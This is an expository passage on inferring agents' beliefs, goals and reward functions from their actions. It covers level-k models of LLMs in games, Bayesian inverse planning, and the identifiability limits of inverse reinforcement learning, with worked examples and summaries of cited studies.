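In a game, the best action also depends on what the other players will do. Level-k models describe a player's beliefs about the others by the number of steps of reasoning the player takes. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. A level-k fit infers the player's beliefs by assuming that it wants the highest payoff, whereas the diagnosis study measured beliefs to infer costs.

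The beauty contest is a standard example. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. At moderate temperatures, the guesses fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, apart from an irregular result at 3 billion. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This guess lies between level 0 and level 1 if level-0 players average 50, but it is level 2 if they pick 100, since two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 is 44.44. The inferred depth of reasoning depends on what the researcher assumes about level 0.

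*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) fitted levels to choices in 144 games with two players and two actions each, using a softmax rule to allow for errors. Human participants, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 were all close to level 1. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, was at 2.07. Suppose Up pays a player 2 if the opponent goes Left and 4 if the opponent goes Right, while Down pays 3 if the opponent goes Left and 1 if the opponent goes Right. A level-1 player expects either move with equal probability and chooses Up, which pays 3 on average against 2 for Down. If the opponent's own payoffs favour Left, a level-2 player anticipates this and chooses Down. Ferraz and colleagues caution that although GPT-OSS chooses like a higher-level player, it may not reason like one internally.

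In some games, a player's action doesn't reveal their level because different levels choose the same action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims exceed it. If level 0 claims a certain bundle, level 1 claims everything else, and level 2 claims the same bundle as level 0. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which the levels they wanted to distinguish all lead to different actions. In one of them, levels 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. The upward jumps make it possible to detect a model that simply subtracts 3 at each step.

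They told four models their opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and checked whether they played one level higher. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 71 to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54%, but was within one level in at least 91%. It calculated each best response correctly but tended to stop one step early against higher-level opponents. Since these models adjusted their play to the opponent over as many as ten levels, a level fitted to their choices would describe their beliefs about a particular opponent more than a fixed limit on their reasoning.

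The models did worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 81–91% in one game and under 3% in another. The models' actions could also be misleading about their beliefs. Against level-9 opponents, their written reasoning identified the opponent's action almost exactly, yet in 64 of 80 trials of one game they played the level-0 action instead of the best response. A researcher who saw only these actions would conclude that the models had no beliefs about their opponent.

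### When a wrong belief looks like selfishness

An observer who misjudges a player's beliefs about others can also misjudge how much the player cares about them. Suppose two players decide whether to cooperate. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $4. One player values each dollar its partner gets as much as 60 cents of its own. For this player, cooperating is better by $0.80 if the partner cooperates and worse by $0.80 if the partner doesn't, so it cooperates only if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

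Now suppose that the partner cooperates 80% of the time, but the player believes the figure is 40%. The player defects. An observer who assumes that the player's belief is accurate will conclude that the player values the partner's dollar at less than 43 cents. A completely selfish player would defect too, so the choice alone does not show that this player cares about its partner.

The same preferences can produce opposite outcomes even when everyone's beliefs are correct. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows that this can happen in a prisoner's dilemma when players lose more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting against a cooperator. In the example, the loss is $2 and the gain is $1. Two players who each value the other's dollar at 60 cents will both cooperate if they expect cooperation and both defect if they expect defection, so their expectations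 are correct either way.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by telling the player a partner's rule or the others' average behaviour. Teo stated the average in a public goods game. Four players each have 20 tokens, and every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, whatever the others do, and a selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing. For each extra token that the others contributed on average, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature. The 7-billion-parameter model added 0.25 to 0.34, but with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18, these estimates are hard to distinguish from zero.

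If the largest model contributes little when it has no information about the others, the reason could therefore be that it expects them to contribute little. Teo interprets the slope as a measure of strategic depth, but it fits better with a preference for matching others' contributions, since deeper reasoning would not make a selfish player contribute more when others do. The slope would also arise if the model's answer drifted towards whatever number appeared in the prompt, and Teo's test does not rule this out.

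## Inferring goals from sequences of actions

The value of a step through a maze usually depends on where it leads, so an observer inferring why an agent took it has to consider the routes it opens up. Bayesian inverse planning does this by adding a planner to the softmax rule.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed the method as an account of how people interpret each other's movements. It begins with a list of candidate goals, which are places in a maze. Until the agent reaches its goal, each step costs 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, and standing still also costs 1. For each candidate goal g, the planner calculates the action value Q_g(s, a). This is minus the expected cost of reaching g from state s when the agent starts with action a. The softmax rule turns these values into the probability of each action:

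P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. Bayes' rule then combines the prior probability of each goal with the probabilities of all the observed actions:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

### Three steps along a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with one possible goal at each end, and each step has a reward of −1. If its goal is d steps to the right, starting with a step right gives a total reward of −d. Starting with a step left gives −(d + 2), because the agent takes that step and then another to undo it. A step towards the goal is therefore worth 2 more than a step away, whatever the distance. The softmax rule makes a step right exp(2β) times as probable under the right-hand goal as under the left-hand one.

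Three steps right multiply the odds on the right-hand goal by exp(6β), where β is the precision the observer assumes. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 20, and an observer with even priors assigns the right-hand goal a probability of 95%. If β is 0.1, the factor is only 1.8 and the probability is 65%. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, so the observer's confidence depends partly on the assumed precision.

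Three steps are too few to estimate the precision β as well as the goal. Because all three go the same way, the best-fitting β is infinite. An observer who considers β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 equally likely can average over the two values, which gives odds of about 5 to 1.

A longer record of actions helps because it also provides evidence about the agent's precision, β. Suppose the agent takes ten steps right and seven left. At any fixed β, these 17 steps give the same odds that the goal is on the right as three steps right would, because each step left cancels a step right. But if the goal is on the right, the β that best fits so many reversals is about 0.18, and at that β the odds are only 2.9 to 1.

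### What people infer from a path

Baker and colleagues showed volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to goal B. When the dot moved around a wall with a gap, volunteers rated B less likely than when it took the same path around a solid wall. The planner predicts this, because going around the wall is a detour on the way to B only if the wall has a gap.

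The researchers compared four assumptions about goals. In the first experiment (16 people), participants judged the goal while the dot was still on its way. In the second (16 people), they saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third (23 people), they saw up to four complete paths and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The correlations between the predictions and people's answers were:

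| Assumption about goals | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single assumption about the dot's goal worked best in every case. Assuming that the goal could change explained why a dot suddenly turned, but a subgoal was needed to explain why a dot passed through the same intermediate point from several starting positions.

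The fitted precision, β, depended on the assumption about goals. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 with one fixed goal and 2.0 with a goal that could change. A model with one fixed goal can only treat a detour as noise, so the fitted precision is lower. Researchers can expect the same effect if they leave the agent's real goal off the list of candidate goals. Similarly, wrongly assumed payoffs drove the estimated precision to zero in the prisoner's dilemma of Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

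These correlations measure agreement with human judgements, not accuracy in inferring true goals, because the experimenters drew the paths. They are good evidence that people attribute goals in roughly this way in simple mazes. Whether the method recovers a real agent's goals depends on how well the planner describes that agent.

### When the agent may be mistaken

The dots in these mazes could supposedly see everything. In a partially observed environment, the agent sees only part of the state and acts on its beliefs about the rest, so the observer has to infer goals and beliefs together:

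P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(beliefₜ | what the agent has seen) × P(actionₜ | beliefₜ, goal)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all time steps t are multiplied together.

Suppose the corridor has a coffee machine at one end and a tea machine at the other, both out of sight. If the observer knows that the agent believes the coffee is on the right, three steps right at a β of 0.5 favour coffee by 20 to 1, as before. If the observer is only 80% sure that the agent believes this, and otherwise expects it to believe the reverse, the odds fall to 3.4 to 1. More steps to the right can never raise the odds above 4 to 1, because they show only that the agent wants whatever it believes is on the right, not which drink it believes that is.

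The agent's behavior on arrival is more informative. If it finds the tea machine and turns back, it probably wanted coffee and was wrong about where to find it. An observer who assumed the agent knew the layout would have to treat the whole walk to the right as a series of errors.

An agent's actions also provide information about the environment if the observer knows that the agent is well informed. In the treasure hunt of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players could pay to watch another player who knew which wizard held an amulet. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, about as long as the other player took to make a turn that showed which wizard had the amulet. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7.0 steps.

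### Planners that stop early

The softmax rule allows for slips in carrying out a plan, but the values it uses come from a planner that has solved the whole problem. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses this rule to infer goals from written descriptions, notes that the rule covers only non-systematic departures from the best action. It therefore doesn't cover the systematic mistakes of an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead.

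Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled such an agent directly. It searches for a route until it has explored a certain number of states, then follows its partial plan to the last state it selected, and searches again from there. The number of states is random. With the settings used in most of their tests, it averages 38. The search is random too, and picks the next state s to explore with probability

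P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A small γ makes the search favour promising states more strongly. The randomness is now in the planning, and the agent carries out each partial plan exactly.

To infer the goal, the researchers simulate many agents, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, they give more weight to the simulated agents that predicted it. They extend a simulated plan only when the real agent reaches the end of the plan or departs from it, so they don't have to solve the whole maze in advance for every goal.

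This model can infer an agent's goal from a plan that fails. Suppose an agent in a maze has one key, and every key works only once. A red gem is behind one door, and a blue gem is behind two doors in a row. A storeroom with its own door contains two more keys. An agent that wants the blue gem should open the storeroom first. Instead, it uses its key on the first door to the blue gem and gets stuck.

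A model that assumes the agent always searches to the end can't explain this move. The move puts both gems out of reach, so the model gives it zero probability under either goal. But an agent that wants the blue gem and stops searching early may well open the outer blue door, because that brings it closer to the gem. Suppose this happens 30% of the time if the agent wants the blue gem, and 2% of the time if it wants the red one. Seeing the move then multiplies the odds that the agent wants the blue gem by 15. In a similar maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method settled on the blue gem just as the agent made its irreversible mistake.

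They also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The method's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model with a full planner. On one path where the agent turned back to fetch a second key, the softmax model kept rating the wrong gem as most likely because it treated the return as an ordinary mistake.

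Part of this advantage may come from the precision (β) assumed for the softmax model, which is 1. That model gives a reward only at the goal, discounted by 10% per step. If the reward is 1, a step that reaches the goal is worth at most 0.19 more than a step away from it, so it is at most about 1.2 times as probable. The model therefore can't quickly assign a high probability to the true goal, even when it ranks the goals correctly. In a larger test on these mazes, the researchers gave the softmax model advance information about which states the agent would visit. Three-quarters of the way along the paths, it ranked the true goal first in 80% of cases, against 74% for the limited planner, but gave that goal a typical probability of only 0.42, against 0.61. Halfway along, however, it ranked the true goal first less often (60% against 74%), so precision is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

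The limited planner also worked reasonably well on agents that it did not describe exactly. Three-quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first for 79% of human players' paths and 80% of optimal paths. Accuracy fell to 53% for simulated agents that gave up searching much sooner than the model assumed, but these agents also behaved more randomly, which made them harder to interpret.

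Planning is only one source of systematic error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) models mistakes about the goal itself as well as mistakes in planning and action, and tests what each type contributes by removing it from the model.

### Candidate goals for a language model agent

Bayes' rule and the product over steps apply unchanged to a language model agent. In a simulated maze, the researcher also knows the rules of the environment. But the researcher has to choose the candidate goals, state description and planner again, and decide whether the agent's written reasoning counts as an action.

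The posterior probabilities add up to 1 across the list of candidates, so some goal will rank highest even if the agent is pursuing none of them. A habit could easily produce this result. Okcu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-20B choose a direction in a maze before any reasoning. The average probability it assigned to the move it eventually made was 0.66 when that move was to the right, 0.37 when it was to the left, and 0.14 when it was up or down. This suggests a bias towards moving right.

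Suppose an agent in the corridor moves right 66% of the time regardless of any goal. It will take three steps right in a row 29% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that wants the right-hand goal and has a β of 0.5. Three steps right therefore favour the right-hand goal over the habit by only 1.4 to 1, although they favour it over the left-hand goal by 20 to 1. Researchers should include habits and random movement among the candidate explanations. They can also start the agent on the far side of the supposed goal, where an agent that wants the goal has to move left to reach it and one with the habit will usually move right.

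If the list of candidate goals is too long, too many of them fit the observed actions. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any path, since one can add a subgoal at every turn. Their prior gives complicated goals a lower probability, so inference favours adding a subgoal only when it explains a large or repeated detour. If the candidates are arbitrary reward functions instead of places, many of them predict exactly the same behaviour, and more observations can't distinguish them.

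Researchers can also have a language model suggest the candidate goals. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use one to propose a small set of hypotheses for each situation and discard the implausible ones. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) similarly treats open-ended goal inference as proposing goals and then filtering them with Bayes' rule. These methods avoid a fixed list of goals, but a goal that is never proposed still has a posterior probability of zero.

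### States, planners and written reasoning

The state description should include everything the agent's next action depends on. Okcu and colleagues made this easy by showing the model the current maze and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model's position, the key and the door then gave 142 possible states. Most practical agents keep a transcript of their actions. Such an agent might avoid a corridor because its transcript records a dead end there. If the state description contains only the agent's position, this sensible detour will look like noise or a different goal.

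It is less clear which planner to assume. A search that explores states one at a time is a plausible model of a person in a maze, but a language model may choose its moves differently. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes the model as inferring a whole response at once, by combining the prompt with a prior over responses learned in training. On this account, the model may make a poor first move because similar responses were common in its training data, rather than because it stopped searching too soon. Researchers can fit several planners and check whether each gives the same inferred goal.

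A researcher could model the agent's written reasoning in two ways. The first is to count each sentence as an action, but this requires the probability of each sentence under each goal, which a maze planner can't calculate. The second is to treat the reasoning only as part of how the agent chooses its move. The researcher can then calculate the likelihood from the moves alone, but this leaves out any evidence about goals in the text.

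Okcu and colleagues studied how a model's written reasoning relates to its move by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to choose. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half may explain the move without having influenced it.

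But the text does affect the choice. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. These results support treating reasoning as part of the process that produces the move, and estimating move probabilities from repeated runs, as Arghal and colleagues did. Researchers who also want to use the text as evidence about goals should report the inference with and without it.

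### Observers and subjects

Most recent work that combines language models with inverse planning uses the models as observers that infer someone else's goals. For example, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants and estimate how likely each movement would be under each one. They then applied Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

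In the main test, a person walks past a Mexican restaurant to a room where they can see the Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat at the Chinese one. This suggests that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined method gave the same ranking only 0.3%, so it had taken into account what the person could see.

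In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the model of the agent and its environment as code, and a separate program does the inference. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot's language model predicts what the human partner would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the partner did.

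In all these studies, the posterior describes the person or agent being watched. A high score shows that the language model can help interpret behaviour, but not what its own goals are. To study the language model itself, researchers have to record its actions and fit a behavioural model to them. Okcu and colleagues did this, although their behavioural model scored each move by the value of the state it led to, without planning a route.

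The distinction also matters when a language model observes another model, because its inferences depend on its own assumptions about how agents choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. GPT-4o's predictions after step-by-step reasoning correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. An observer with this bias is likely to mistake errors for preferences. Similarly, an observer in the corridor example who assumed a β of 0.5 for an agent whose β is 0.1 would conclude from three steps that the odds are 20 to 1 when they should be 1.8 to 1.

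## Rewards that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning considers every possible reward function instead of the short list of candidate goals. Some of these functions produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart even if they know how the agent turns rewards into actions. If the observer also has to infer how the agent does this, they can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is seeking a reward or avoiding it.

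### Checking as a means or as an end

Suppose an email assistant starts with a draft. It can send the draft, which ends the task, or check it first. After checking, it can send or discard the email, and either action ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Here are two reward functions for the assistant, with the action values they produce:

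| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Action value 1 | Action value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the draft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check the draft | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Send the checked email | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Discard the checked email | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Under reward 1, the assistant checks a draft only because a checked email is worth more when sent. Under reward 2, it gains nothing from sending emails, but it is rewarded for checking them and penalised for discarding them afterwards. Both rewards lead to the same choices, because checking beats sending the draft by 0.8 and sending a checked email beats discarding it by 2. With a precision of 1, the assistant checks 69% of drafts and sends 88% of checked emails.

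Reward 2 comes from reward 1 by potential shaping. To shape a reward, choose a number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the end of the task, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 1 for the draft and 2 for the checked email. Entering a state adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which the discount reduces to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. The only term left is −Φ(s) for the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax choice probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between action values.

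In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that a softmax policy determines the reward function up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward. For example, if a tool call succeeds half the time, an agent that gets 10 for a success and 0 for a failure expects 5 from each call. An agent that gets 5 either way expects the same, so the two will make the call equally often. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the precision, the discount factor and the probability of each next state, and has enough data to know the policy exactly.

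We can also measure the ambiguity by counting, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) do in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function that depends only on the state and action contains nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the email example, these are the two values of Φ. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax agent that allows for its own future randomness when it plans, any assignment of values to the states is consistent with the observed policy and corresponds to exactly one reward function.

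This ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want to predict or imitate the assistant in the environment where we observed it. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all reward functions consistent with a softmax policy rank every possible policy in the same order in that environment. The ambiguity does matter if we want to know whether sending correct emails is one of the assistant's goals.

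### Why imperfect choices can reveal more

An assistant that always took the best action would check every draft and send every checked email. We would learn which action it values more in each state, but not by how much. Discarding a checked email could be worse than sending it by 0.01 or by 1,000. An optimal policy leaves undetermined everything about the reward that a softmax policy does, as well as the sizes of these gaps. Skalse and colleagues' exact result also assumes that the agent sometimes takes every action tied for best, so that the observer can see the ties. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour.

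A softmax chooser makes fewer errors as the gap in value between two options grows, so its error rate indicates the size of that gap. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some decisions between two actions, a softmax policy identifies the reward exactly, while a perfectly rational policy provides no information about it. This advantage is smaller in practice when precision is very high, as in the bandit studies, because errors are then too rare to measure.

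Systematic errors can also help an observer infer an agent's reward. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues compared drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, with four possible reward functions. Those who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. Those who planned 3 steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which gave the observer about enough information to narrow the four candidates to two. The researchers also simulated several other biases, including optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments. After 30 steps, all but one of these biases, at least at some strength, let the observer infer the reward better than perfect rationality did. Throughout, the observer knew the agent's bias and how strong it was.

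### Combining several environments

A new environment can distinguish between reward functions that were equivalent in the old one. Suppose a colleague takes over each email as soon as the assistant has checked it, so checking now ends the task. Under reward 1, the assistant gets 1 for sending the draft and 0 for checking it, and it checks only 27% of drafts. Under reward 2, it still checks 69%, so we can tell from the checking rate whether it values checking as a means or as an end.

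These two environments together determine Φ for the checked email but not for the draft. The assistant never returns to the draft, so adding the same amount to both of its rewards there would not change any choice. Removing this ambiguity would require an environment where the assistant can choose whether to enter the draft state.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition under which an agent's choices in two environments determine its reward function up to a constant. The agent must have the same reward function in both environments, and the environments must differ sufficiently in their discount factors or next-state probabilities. Roughly, they differ sufficiently if every change to the state values, other than adding a constant, would alter the agent's choices in at least one environment. The result doesn't apply if no single reward function fits both sets of choices.

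If the environments are too similar, small measurement errors have large effects. Under reward 1, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 in the original email task reduces the advantage of checking from 0.80 to 0.78. Dividing this drop of 0.02 by the 0.01 change in the discount factor gives the value of having a checked email, which is 2. But an error of 0.05 in measuring the drop would change this estimate by 5.

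Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who designs the environments. They assume the agent always acts optimally and its reward depends only on its state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, which eliminates half the candidates in each round. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of α to find the value at which the agent is indifferent. If that value is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

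Each experiment tests all the states at once, so measuring the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 takes only about 20 experiments. The rewards are still measured relative to the worst and best states, since a perfect maximiser's choices don't reveal the scale of its rewards.

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which it passes on the way when it can. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, the agent goes to y. This shows that it values y and limits how much less y can be worth than x. Without such experiments, the inferred rewards can be badly wrong. In simulations where the largest reward was 10, even the best method based on a single maze had an average error of more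 than 5 on the square it judged least accurately.

### What an evaluator of language models can control

An evaluator testing a language model agent can meet several of these assumptions more easily than a psychologist can. In a simulated environment, the evaluator knows the probability of each next state and can change it. The evaluator can also start the same model from any state as often as necessary, and the model has no memory of earlier trials. Arghal and colleagues' repeated runs in small mazes show that estimating a policy this way is practical, at least when there are few states.

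The discount factor is harder because a language model agent has no discount setting that a researcher could read or change. An evaluator could tell the agent that the task may end after any step with a given probability, which should make it discount later rewards more, but only if it takes this into account. Amin and Singh's assumption of perfect choices will usually fail as well, and a single mistaken choice would send their search into the wrong half of the range. Repeating each choice and taking the majority would help if the mistakes are random, but not if they come from a bias such as favouring the first option.

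The most doubtful assumption is that the reward function stays the same when the environment changes. Changing the environment usually means changing the prompt, and the studies of portfolios and diagnoses found that prompt changes could shift the fitted risk aversion and error costs considerably. An evaluator can test this assumption by fitting a reward function in two environments and using it to predict choices in a third. If the predictions fail, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell which from this test alone.

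### When the planner is unknown

All these results assume the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use "planner" for any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer now has to infer both the planner and the reward.

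Even an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, so a lack of data isn't the problem. For each reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy, though that planner might ignore the reward completely.

A less artificial example is an agent that minimises reward. One assistant maximises reward 1, and another minimises the negative of that reward, which is −1 for sending a draft and −2 for sending a checked email. The two act alike in every environment, so the methods in the previous sections can't separate them. The softmax rule has the same ambiguity because it multiplies utility by precision, so reversing the sign of both leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers who allow only positive precision are therefore already assuming that the agent seeks what it values.

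Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't settle whether the agent wants a reward or its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R requires only two changes of sign, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

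Some useless explanations are also very simple. In one, the planner follows the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. A short program can calculate the policy from any planner and reward that explain it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. These two add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible.

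In the final step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended explanation is more complex than these, and they argue for this informally. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so an account of someone's mistakes contains information that isn't in their policy.

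This conjecture is less convincing for a simple artificial agent, whose planner and goal might take only a few lines to describe. Even then, simplicity would not favour the intended explanation by much, because the useless explanations could use the same few lines to calculate the policy and would be almost as short. A stronger objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by considering only reasonable languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

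They conclude that observers need assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A language model's training provides some of this information. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so if developers trained an agent with a reward for reaching a goal square, the agent more plausibly seeks the square than tries and fails to avoid it. This helps determine the sign of the reward, but it doesn't show that the agent values the square for its own sake.

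### The cost of assuming the wrong planner

An assumption about the planner can decide between explanations, but it can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes matter for an observer who assumes a softmax policy:

| Mistake | What the observer can still recover |
|---|---|
| Wrong precision | The ranking of all policies |
| Wrong kind of error, although the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | The best policies |
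| Wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities of the next states | Nothing with certainty, however small the mistake |

The constant slip rate from the discussion of precision is an example of the second kind. An observer who assumed softmax errors would infer the right best action but the wrong utility gaps. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that the model of a perfectly rational agent is not robust to any misspecification.

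Shaping explains why a small mistake about the discount factor can be so damaging. If we start from reward 1 and set Φ to 200 for the checked email and 0 for the draft, checking earns 180 and sending the checked email earns −198. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of checking is 180 − 0.9 × 198 = 1.8, the same as under reward 1. With a discount factor of 0.91, the value falls to −0.18, and the assistant should send the draft unchecked, which earns 1. Under reward 1 it should still check, so two reward functions that are indistinguishable at 0.9 lead to different actions at 0.91.

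This is a worst case. If we knew that the reward for sending a checked email was 2, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 would change the inferred difference between the rewards for checking and sending the draft by only 0.02. We could also limit this error by ruling out very large rewards, but that would be another assumption about the agent.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations of more typical cases, an observer who treated agents with other biases as softmax choosers could make worse inferences than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. An observer who assumes that it considered both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked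 much better than assuming softmax errors. An approximate model of the agent's limitations is therefore useful, although the simulations covered only small environments in which the researchers knew the true rewards.

The same reward can also lead to different behaviour depending on how an agent handles its own changing preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and receive 30 one step later. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home instead. An agent that foresaw this would never buy the membership.

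An observer who assumes a constant discount factor may conclude that the first agent likes being a member, because it pays for a membership it doesn't use. Modelling the agent correctly helps, but the paper proves that the agent's behaviour still generally doesn't determine which policy would be best for the same reward under a constant discount factor. The result also covers agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, which may be a better description of some language model agents.

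### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

A reward function inferred in one environment may not predict behaviour in another. If a software update raises the success rate of the earlier tool call from 50% to 90%, the agent that gets 10 for a success now expects 9 from each call, while the agent that gets 5 either way still expects 5. The two agents behaved identically before the update. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's results change, reward functions consistent with the earlier behaviour can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. This result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. The second email environment was informative because we assumed that the reward for checking stayed the same whether or not the task then ended.

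Bellot and colleagues show with their medical example that predictions can fail even when the observer knows exactly what the agent wants. They also derive the exact condition for ruling out an action in a new environment, assuming that the agent chooses whatever it believes will work best and that its beliefs about its actions are correct where we observe it.

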